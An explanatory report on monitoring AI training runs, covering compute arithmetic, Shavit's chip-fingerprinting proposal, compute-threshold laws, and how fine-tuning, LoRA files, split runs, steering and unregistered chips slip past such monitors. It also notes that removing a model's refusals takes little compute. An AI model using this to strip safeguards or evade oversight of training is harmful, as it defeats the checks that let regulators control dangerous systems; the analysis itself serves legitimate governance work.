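# Can fine-tuning escape the monitoring of AI training, and why do rules focus on large training runs?

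## How models are trained and changed, and what a monitor can see

Training-process monitoring means checking how a developer trains an AI model by examining the chips it uses, the records it keeps or the reports it files. It is separate from testing the finished model. Most monitoring designs focus on the largest training runs, which are hard to hide because they use thousands of specialised chips for months. Several laws also focus on these runs by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or limit applies.

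However, anyone with a copy of a finished model can train it further for a tiny fraction of the original cost, and the altered model may do things the original refused to do or did badly. These changes can leave little or no trace in a system built to monitor large training runs. How serious this is depends on the kind of change and on what the monitor looks at.

### From pre-training to distillation

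A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it processes text. It reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Pre-training is the first stage of training and traditionally by far the largest. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of varied text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

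Everything after that is post-training. Its most familiar form is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand well-written answers or a collection of medical images. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026), which surveys 48 ways to adapt a model, notes that "fine-tuning" may refer to updating every weight, updating some layers while the rest stay frozen, or training small added components.

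Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Suppose one block of the original weights is a table W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a realistic size for a large model. LoRA trains two thin tables, B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and the model computes with W + BA instead of W. The thin tables hold about 262,000 numbers and W holds 67 million, so the developer trains one number for every 256 in W. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, or keep it as a small separate file and attach it when needed.

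In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times without example answers to copy, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems by working through them at length, mostly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Reasoning training has quickly become important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger pre-training runs, but those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

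Reinforcement learning still builds on what a model learned in pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess. They pre-trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's prediction error after pre-training was a good forecast of its puzzle score after reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained for longer also improved faster. A 1-billion-weight model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. These models are small, and the relation may differ in larger commercial ones.

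Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Since a teacher must already exist, distillation cannot directly push the best models further, but it spreads their abilities to other models using little computation. The research group Epoch AI lists distillation among the uses of computation that matter for performance but that existing measures miss, since the computation counted for the student leaves out what went into the teacher.

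### Counting the computation

The unit of that accounting is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on adjusting a model's weights, and for language models a short rule estimates it well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, explains the factor of six. To make a prediction for each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change takes twice as many, another 4 FLOP.

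A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) prefer this method for regulators because developers do not have to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. They give the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, a common training chip, as close to 10^15 FLOP per second, and typical utilisation as 20% to 60%.

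By the rule, pre-training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4.4 million chip-hours, or three months on 2,000 H100s.

The small job is to fine-tune this model on 10 million tokens, which could be 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. Because it uses so little text, it takes only 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1.5 million times less than pre-training. That is roughly three hours of work for one H100, though in practice several chips would share the work and finish sooner, because the weights alone fill about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than one H100 holds. Erben and colleagues note that with LoRA, a frozen weight takes 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, since there is no need to compute how it should change. This reduces the small job to about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, but LoRA's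 larger saving is in memory.

The large job is 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning on the same model, about 16% of the compute used in the original run. The rule's multiplier is different here. Shen and colleagues count 2 FLOP per parameter for generating each token of an attempt, 6 for training on it, and often 2 more for comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, a common way to keep it from changing too much. At 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token, 10^24 FLOP is enough for 1.4 to 1.8 trillion tokens of problems and attempts.

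| | Original run | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of training | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 10 million | 1.4 to 1.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Share of original run | 100% | 0.00007% | 16% |
| H100 chip-hours | 4.4 million (40% utilisation) | 3 (40% utilisation) | 1.4 million (20% utilisation) |

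Utilisation is lower for the large job because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating text, which uses chips less fully than training does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. The large job needs only 16% of the original run's FLOP, but at half the utilisation it takes about a third as many chip-hours. It therefore looks bigger to a monitor who counts chip-hours than to one who counts FLOP.

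Later training can take so much compute partly because reinforcement learning extracts little information from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a model more than a million tokens and end in a pass or fail. Such a task yields less than one bit of information per million tokens generated. At that length, the large job would amount to fewer than two million attempts.

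Many real modifications fall between the two jobs in size, and some go beyond them. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of preference tuning, which trains a model towards the better of two answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on a model of 405 billion parameters. Fine-tuning by the original developer of a model that size took perhaps 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of its pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also found that the share was usually about 1%, with a largest case of about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. The shares have since grown. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for one family of language models took about 1.4 million chip-hours, 17% of the total, not counting the generation of data beforehand. A job as large as the larger of the two is therefore an ordinary part of building a reasoning model.

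All these figures are rough. For a 70-billion-parameter model of the Llama 2 family, *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) puts the full count of operations at 1.20 times what the rule gives, and Erben and colleagues found that the rule and the hardware method differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. These errors are too small to matter next to a gap of 1.5 million times, and more precise arithmetic would not make the small job show up in a total. They do matter for the large job, because an uncertainty of 20% in the original run is bigger than the job itself. A monitor who only compared a model's estimated total with the developer's declared total could therefore miss the large job, and would need to see it as a separate piece of work to find it.

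### Three things to check

People who write about monitoring often call the party that checks compliance the "verifier" and the developer that must demonstrate compliance the "prover". The terms come from cryptography, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses them in a proposal to monitor AI chips. A verifier could examine the amount of compute, the content of the training, or the finished weights.

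The amount of compute is the least intrusive of these to check. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and can report this without looking at the customer's data. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checks designed for the use of thousands of chips over several months, and deliberately excludes smaller activity. The original run of the 70-billion-parameter model is within that range. The large job is near the lower end, at 2,000 chips for one month, or two months if utilisation drops to 10%, and the small job is far below it.

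The content of training covers the data, the method and the settings. Shavit's examples are whether a text dataset contains code for breaking into computers, and what fraction of the training steps used reinforcement learning. A verifier needs this kind of information because harmful and harmless training can run on the same chips for the same number of hours and differ only in code and data. Some of it is coarsely visible from outside. Erben and colleagues suggest that how a customer's chips are connected and how long they run can help to distinguish a big training run from other work. The rest has to come from the prover's records, and somebody must then establish that the records are true and complete. Baker and colleagues separate the task of confirming that declared work was what the prover said it was from the task of confirming that no undeclared work took place. An honest record of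 the small job would immediately expose its purpose, but someone who runs it on a few privately owned chips has no reason to keep a record or hand it over.

A verifier can check the finished weights by comparing them with an earlier copy or by testing how the model behaves. This can reveal a change however little computation it took, but the verifier needs access to the right version of the model. A LoRA file kept separately leaves the main weights unchanged, so a comparison that ignored the file would find nothing. Afdideh and colleagues also point to techniques such as activation steering, which alters the signals inside a model while it runs, and knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in it. Both can change behaviour substantially with almost no compute. Steering involves no training run, so even perfect oversight of training would miss it.

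### Three effects of a modification

A training job that escapes monitoring matters only for its effects, and its size is a poor guide to them. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, means undoing the training that makes it refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This need not teach the model anything new. The model already had most of the abilities it shows afterwards, so the danger depends on how capable it was before the change. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the most exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that their safeguards are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the models after release.

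A small amount of extra training can make a model better at one kind of task. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard test of mathematical word problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models improved in this way still seem less flexible across subjects than large ones. But someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one narrow skill, if that skill is the dangerous one.

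Raising a model's general ability improves it on a wide range of tasks, including ones the extra training did not cover. Compute thresholds try to track this effect, on the reasoning that more training compute generally produces a more capable model. Post-training weakens that link. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost.

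One job can have more than one of these effects. Experiments must determine whether small jobs affect safeguards and large jobs affect general ability, because neither link is true by definition. A three-hour job that removes a weak model's refusals may escape every monitor and do little harm, while a month of reinforcement learning that makes a strong model much stronger would do more to undermine a rule on large runs if it went undetected. So in each case, the question is which modifications escape which check and how much that matters.

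## The 2023 proposal to monitor AI chips, and the size of run it can catch

Shavit's design for monitoring AI chips starts with a fragment of a model's weights and traces it back to the training that produced it. The design assumes a prover who may want to break a training rule, but only if it expects not to be caught. The prover could be a company regulated by its own government, or a state that has signed an agreement with a rival.

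### From the chip to the inspector

Developers split a large model's weights into pieces, one for each chip, and every piece changes after each training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) interrupts training at random moments and copies the piece then in memory to the developer's own storage. It also computes a hash of that piece, a short string that identifies it because nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. The firmware stores the hash in on-chip memory that only it can write to, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one.

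An inspector can learn almost nothing from a fingerprint alone. It is useful because the training data, their order, the settings and the random starting point almost completely determine the weights at any moment. The developer therefore keeps a record of each run, including periodic copies of the full weights, and gives the verifier hashes of that record. The two sides then repeat parts of the training on a small cluster of chips that both trust, to confirm that the record leads to the fingerprint. Shavit left open how to do this step securely and efficiently. If the record is genuine, the verifier can use it to check any rule about the run's compute, data or method.

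The developer must report every fingerprint that its chips log. To catch omissions, inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, compare the stored fingerprints with the reports and look for signs of tampering. An owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, but most ways of doing so leave visible damage, so inspectors need to examine the chips physically. Owners who do not want inspectors in their data centres can send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

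Random selection only works if the inspectors have a complete list of chips, so the last part of the design is a register of who owns each one. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind that efficient training needs. An international body could count the chips at these factories, follow them through packaging to the first buyer, and record every later sale or loss. The inspections also test the register, since an owner who has secretly sold a chip cannot show it to the inspectors.

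### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections depends on how likely a single one is to succeed. Call this chance q:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

The verifier then needs to inspect at least s chips in each monitoring period:

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (M / T)

The symbols are:

- H, the size limit for a run, in FLOP
- a, the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
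- T, the length of the run in days
- C, the number of chips the prover owns
- f, the average number of fingerprints a chip logs per day
- M, the length of a monitoring period in days
- p, the probability with which the verifier wants to catch the run

A run of H FLOP over T days takes at least H / (a × T) chips. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The factor in brackets is the chance that the chip logged at least one fingerprint during the monitoring period. Multiplying these two probabilities gives q. The chance that all s inspections in a period miss the run is (1 − q)^s, and a run that lasts several periods must go undetected in each one. Setting the chance that this happens to 1 − p gives the formula for s.

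Shavit assumes that each chip is an H100 running at peak speed, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Each chip logs a fingerprint every ten days on average, so f is 0.1. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. At these settings, that is about 3,630 chip-days, or 121 chips working for 30 days. If the owner has 100,000 chips, one inspection has a 0.12% chance of picking a chip that took part. Such a chip has a 95% chance of having logged a fingerprint, so q, the chance that one inspection picks a chip with a fingerprint from the run, is 0.115%. The verifier would need about 2,000 inspections a month, or 24,300 a year. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy 3,800 chips, the verifier would need 771 a year.

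| Run | Size in FLOP | Chips needed for 30 days | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 121 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 222 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 988 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,800 | 771 | 77,200 |
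| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

The inspection figures are Shavit's, and some are a little high, apparently because they use an approximation of the logarithm that is accurate only when q is small. The exact formula gives 758 instead of 771, and 45 instead of 60. With either formula, a run ten times smaller takes about ten times as many inspections, and so does a stock of chips ten times larger.

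The last column matters because several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run. To account for this, Shavit treats all the chips in the world as if they had one owner. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but that number no longer seems far off. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

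An owner gains little by changing how many chips a run uses and for how long. Using fewer chips for longer makes each round of inspections less likely to include one of them, but the run has to go undetected through more rounds. Shavit found that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run stretched to 100 times its original length. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of fingerprints is spread over more chips.

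### What the small job and the large job leave behind

Shavit did not work through any fine-tuning examples. The figures below are a new calculation, which applies the paper's settings to the two modifications of the 70-billion-parameter model. It needs only one rule:

expected fingerprints = logging rate × chip-days

The large job, 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, takes about 11,600 chip-days at peak speed. At 0.1 fingerprints per chip-day, it leaves about 1,160 fingerprints. The small job, 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP of fine-tuning, takes 0.049 chip-days, or 70 minutes on one chip. It leaves about 0.005 fingerprints on average, so roughly one small job in 200 would leave any.

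Real jobs run below peak speed, and a slower job leaves more fingerprints because it takes longer and the firmware logs by time. The large job would leave about 5,800 fingerprints at 20% utilisation. The small job would leave an average of 0.012 at 40% utilisation, or about one for every 80 jobs.

Inspecting more chips would not solve this, because the small job would usually leave no fingerprint on any of the owner's chips. The verifier would have to raise the logging rate instead. For a 90% chance of at least one fingerprint from a 70-minute job, every chip would have to log about 47 a day, or one every half hour. On a 2,000-chip training run, that would cause more than one interruption per second, compared with one every seven minutes at Shavit's rate. Each interruption can hold up all the other chips, since they work in step.

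Even if the chip happens to log a fingerprint during a fine-tuning run, LoRA makes that fingerprint less useful. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so a fingerprint of them would match the unmodified model and look like ordinary use. The firmware would also have to log the small tables that LoRA adds, which may be elsewhere in memory. Shavit already lists finding the weights in memory as a difficulty for the design, because different training programs put them in different places.

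A developer who fine-tunes on monitored chips still risks detection. Inspectors cannot tell from a piece of weights whether it came from a small run or a large one, so Shavit's proposal requires records for every run that left a fingerprint on an inspected chip, whatever its size. Inspectors would occasionally discover a small run this way. But they would be looking for large runs, and the developer could give them an honest record of a small one without having broken any rule about size.

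### Runs just over the limit, and runs in pieces

A large training run leaves many fingerprints, but only those made after it passes the limit of H FLOP show that it broke the rule. An earlier fingerprint could also have come from a run that stopped at the limit. A run that ends just past the limit leaves very few fingerprints that show a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, which continue for at least another H FLOP after crossing the limit. A verifier who wants the guarantee to begin at 10^25 FLOP can set the limit at half that, but will need about twice as many inspections.

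Shavit suggests that missing a violation of less than double may not matter much, because a model's error falls slowly as compute grows. The argument is reasonable for longer pre-training but weaker for later enhancements, which can improve a model far more than would be expected from the compute they use, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips stops pre-training at a limit of 10^25 FLOP and then adds the large job. The part over the limit is a tenth of what the inspectors have planned for. With 771 inspections a year and chips running at peak speed, they would have about a one in five chance of finding a fingerprint from it. But reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. At 20% utilisation, the job would take five times as much chip time, raising the chance to about two in three.

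A rule aimed at reinforcement learning itself would do better. Shavit considers rules that combine a limit on one kind of training, such as reinforcement learning for writing code, with a limit on the resulting model's performance. The training limit would have to be 5 × 10^23 FLOP to guarantee catching the large job. This would require about 15,300 inspections a year for the owner of 100,000 chips, about 20 times as many as for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

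A developer could also try to report one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the last one ended and each below the limit. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated by a known method from a short number, called a seed. The verifier can generate the same weights from the seed and compare them with the run's starting weights. Already trained weights will not match, so the developer has to declare the pieces as a single run.

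This rule is awkward for fine-tuning, which always starts from trained weights. The original developer could report the large job as a continuation of pre-training, for a total of 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But someone who downloaded the model has no record of its pre-training to attach. Shavit does not address this case. A working system would probably need a list of released models that count as valid starting points, and a decision on how much of their earlier compute to include.

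### Chips outside the system

These probabilities apply only to chips that log fingerprints and appear in the register. When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even to find them. The design also does not cover consumer graphics cards. The verifier therefore cannot rule out any training run small enough to fit on these unmonitored chips.

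That floor may be high enough for the large job to go undetected. At 20% utilisation, 1,000 unregistered H100s would finish the large job in about two months, and the small job could run on a handful of them.

Shavit expected the floor to matter less over time, as newer chips outpaced old ones and large runs continued to need fast connections between chips. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with linked chips, compared with 64 for a top gaming card of the same generation. Slow connections have since become less of an obstacle. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups are pre-training models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are still small, but fine-tuning needs less computation than pre-training.

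Even some registered chips may not keep logs. Data centres use the same hardware for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish that work from training on the chip itself. Until there is one, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only chips whose owners agree to monitoring.

Shavit's design does not apply to small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing large models, though Shavit concedes that such training can cause substantial harm. The design also cannot stop people from copying weights, so once a developer has trained a model in breach of a rule, others can copy it undetected and run it on consumer hardware. Using hardware to prevent any of this would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

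The design would miss most fine-tuning because the runs are usually small. The firmware would log weights the same way during pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the design could catch a large fine-tuning run on monitored chips.

### Chip features in 2026

Ansari rated 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection of data centres is possible now. Chip registers and software that estimates a chip's location need engineering work but no fundamental research. The logging and record-checking central to Shavit's design rank lower, among ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

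On-chip meters that count FLOP are in the same category. The H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest owner because Nvidia built them to find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. A programme that began in 2026 would therefore not reach enough chips until the early 2030s.

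Some of the technology already exists. Current AI chips have secure boot, which is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved firmware, and a monitoring system could use it to keep owners from removing the logging software. Baker and colleagues doubt that present versions would withstand an attack by a determined state. They point out that lone researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. If the chips had to be replaced, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

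Nvidia now offers data-centre operators a free service called Fleet Intelligence, which tracks the power use, temperature, utilisation and faults of their chips. On its two newest chip generations, the service also verifies that nobody has altered the firmware, which Shavit's inspectors would also need to know. But the service is optional, and it collects data about the machines but does not take fingerprints of the weights. According to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, the software can also estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in signals to Nvidia's servers.

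American lawmakers have also concentrated on location. The Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him the company could meet them. In December 2026 the House added the act to its annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

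Location checks would help keep a register like Shavit's accurate, though inspectors could not use them to find out what a chip had trained. The bill may be too loose even to keep the register accurate. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that on-site audits are only one of several options in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived.

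## Why rules aim at large training runs

Shavit's design catches large runs and lets most fine-tuning through, and laws that set compute thresholds do much the same. Supporters of these rules know about the gap. Their reasons for accepting it are spread over several works, which together make an argument with five premises:

1. The most dangerous new abilities appear first in models that needed large-scale training.
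2. Large training runs are visible, because they need many specialised chips, a lot of power and hardware from very few suppliers.
3. A small modification needs a base model that someone trained at scale, so governments can apply control there.
4. A little compute buys little general ability.
5. Policing small jobs would mean surveilling personal computers.

Governments can enforce a rule on large training runs, and benefit from it, without catching every small modification. The rule has to work on the runs it covers, and enough of the danger has to come from those runs.

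The premises support different parts of that conclusion. If inspectors could no longer detect large runs, they couldn't enforce the rule. If dangerous abilities appeared in small runs, or if a small amount of training could turn a weak model into a strong one, inspectors could still enforce the rule, but it would prevent less harm. The objection to surveillance is a reason not to close the gap by extending the rule to everyone who owns a graphics card.

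Most of this argument rests on empirical claims about where dangerous abilities first appear, how visible large runs are, and how much ability a small amount of compute adds. The answers can change with the technology. The premise about base models is partly true by definition, since fine-tuning always starts from an existing model, but whether anyone still controls that model is an empirical question. The surveillance premise is mainly moral, although it assumes that small jobs run on personal computers.

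### Why the largest spenders tend to get there first

Training keeps getting cheaper, which might seem to undermine the first premise. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the developers who spend most on compute would still reach new abilities before anyone else. They write a model's performance p as a function of i, the money spent on training compute:

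p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations that a given amount of money buys, which rises as chips improve. The function f_a gives the performance that a given number of operations produces, which rises as algorithms improve.

An improvement in either one has two effects. It lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. Developers with large budgets benefit from these improvements too, so they stay ahead and keep finding new abilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else reaches them.

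The delay can be short. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 had cost to train two years earlier. If prices keep falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $1 million in four years.

Pilz and colleagues think the leaders' advantage is larger in practice than in this simple model, because the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their better algorithms secret. The advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer improves them in any useful way.

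However, a model that can help design a weapon can still do so after the leading developers have moved on, and by then many more people can train one like it. Pilz and colleagues therefore conclude that overseeing the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to learn what is coming and build defences, but warn that attackers may have a lasting advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology. A leading developer can also eliminate that time by releasing its model's weights.

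The same reasoning applies to unmonitored chips. In two months, 1,000 unregistered H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of a 10^25 limit. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition. If language models improved at that pace, then about 20 months from now a two-month run on those 1,000 chips could produce a model as capable as today's 10^25-FLOP models. If the limit stays fixed, developers will therefore be able to train increasingly capable models below it.

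In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including post-training. In the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to matter. Another user replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

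A run of 10^26 FLOP is still large. At 40% utilisation it would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months, and all the monitoring designs discussed so far are meant to detect runs of that size. The disclosure suggests that the gap between a leading run and one that could go unnoticed is smaller than some supporters of monitoring had assumed, but it does not show that dangerous abilities have begun to appear in small runs.

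### Why compute is easier to watch than a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed defence of the second premise. Its 19 authors come from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. Lennart Heim also co-wrote both *Training Compute Thresholds* and the paper on compute efficiency, so the supporting literature is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Sastry, Heim and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to a model, and with the trained model itself, on four properties: how easily an outsider can find it (detectability), how easily its owner can keep others from using it (excludability), how easily someone can measure it (quantifiability), and how few suppliers it comes from.

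| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are subjective, but the case for targeting compute is fairly concrete. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The largest data centres cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power supply. Only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

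The way training has grown also makes it more visible. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the compute a dollar buys has taken two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which need more buildings and electricity.

Most large data centres contain general-purpose machines, however, and an inspector cannot tell from a satellite image what the chips inside are training. Owners could also hide a site underground, at considerable expense. Sastry and colleagues add that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run across many locations. Start-ups have since done this with small models, as Ansari noted in a review of hardware mechanisms.

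The trained model's low scores are the main reason to act before it exists. Running one copy takes little compute, so regulators cannot expect to find every computer running one. Someone can also steal the weights, or the developer can publish them. Even a small deployment can do great harm, for instance if someone uses a model to design a pathogen and shares the design. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on using AI need support from rules on training it. They compare this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

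The time to act on the small job is therefore before the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model releases its weights. A regulator who will never see the fine-tuning can still ask what it could do. Heim and Koessler think a thorough evaluation should include fine-tuning the model and applying other enhancements to bring out as much of its ability as possible. OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before releasing an open-weight model. If testing shows that a few hours of extra training would make the model dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private.

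This kind of control doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute controls work less well once the weights are easy to get. The third premise is therefore stronger for future models than for past ones, and it depends on developers being willing, or obliged, to withhold a model.

### How much ability a little compute buys

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training with less compute. Heim and Koessler are not very worried about this, because with a given design and method, less compute generally produces a weaker model. By contrast, they say, a developer might be able to stay below a threshold based on a benchmark score without giving up much real ability.

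Later training can also improve a model, but in 2024 Heim and Koessler expected its gains to stay limited for the foreseeable future. They thought enhancements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model overtake others that had received orders of magnitude more pre-training. They also cited evidence that some enhancements work better on larger models, in which case the biggest developers would gain the most from them.

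On this basis, they advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training. The established scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's compute and its prediction error, describe only pre-training. Fine-tuning also added little to the total compute. Many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting every version would burden many of them. To allow for better methods in future, a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower than it otherwise would.

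Part of the advice still holds, because it remains impractical to measure every fine-tuned version of a popular model. But later training is no longer reliably small. A regulator who followed the advice would not count any of the reinforcement learning that took 17% of one model family's chip-hours. Reasoning training has also produced large gains since 2024, which reopens the question of whether later training can lift a model past rivals with far more pre-training.

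Even organisations that want strict limits are unsure about this premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, has drafted an example of an international agreement to restrict AI training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists the weaknesses of the draft's limits. One is that researchers understand how compute relates to ability fairly well for pre-training, but much less well for post-training and for compute used when a model is run.

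The fourth premise is only about general ability, so it holds even though a small fine-tuning job can remove a model's refusals or sharpen one narrow skill. Sastry and colleagues treat narrow models that need little compute but have dangerous abilities as a separate problem, one they say will probably require methods other than compute governance.

### Personal computers and rented chips

The fifth premise is Shavit's ethical objection, which is also political. Governments would run the monitoring, and some governments are authoritarian. Shavit considers the design's inability to detect small-scale training an advantage, because it limits how far such a government could abuse the design. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend, as their first safeguard, excluding small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from any controls.

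This reasoning fits someone who fine-tunes a small model at home on a gaming card, but it fits the three-chip-hour job less well. The 70-billion-parameter model is too big for an ordinary personal computer, so many people would rent chips to modify it. Renting them would cost about $5 at $1.80 an hour for an H100, the price Heim and Koessler assume.

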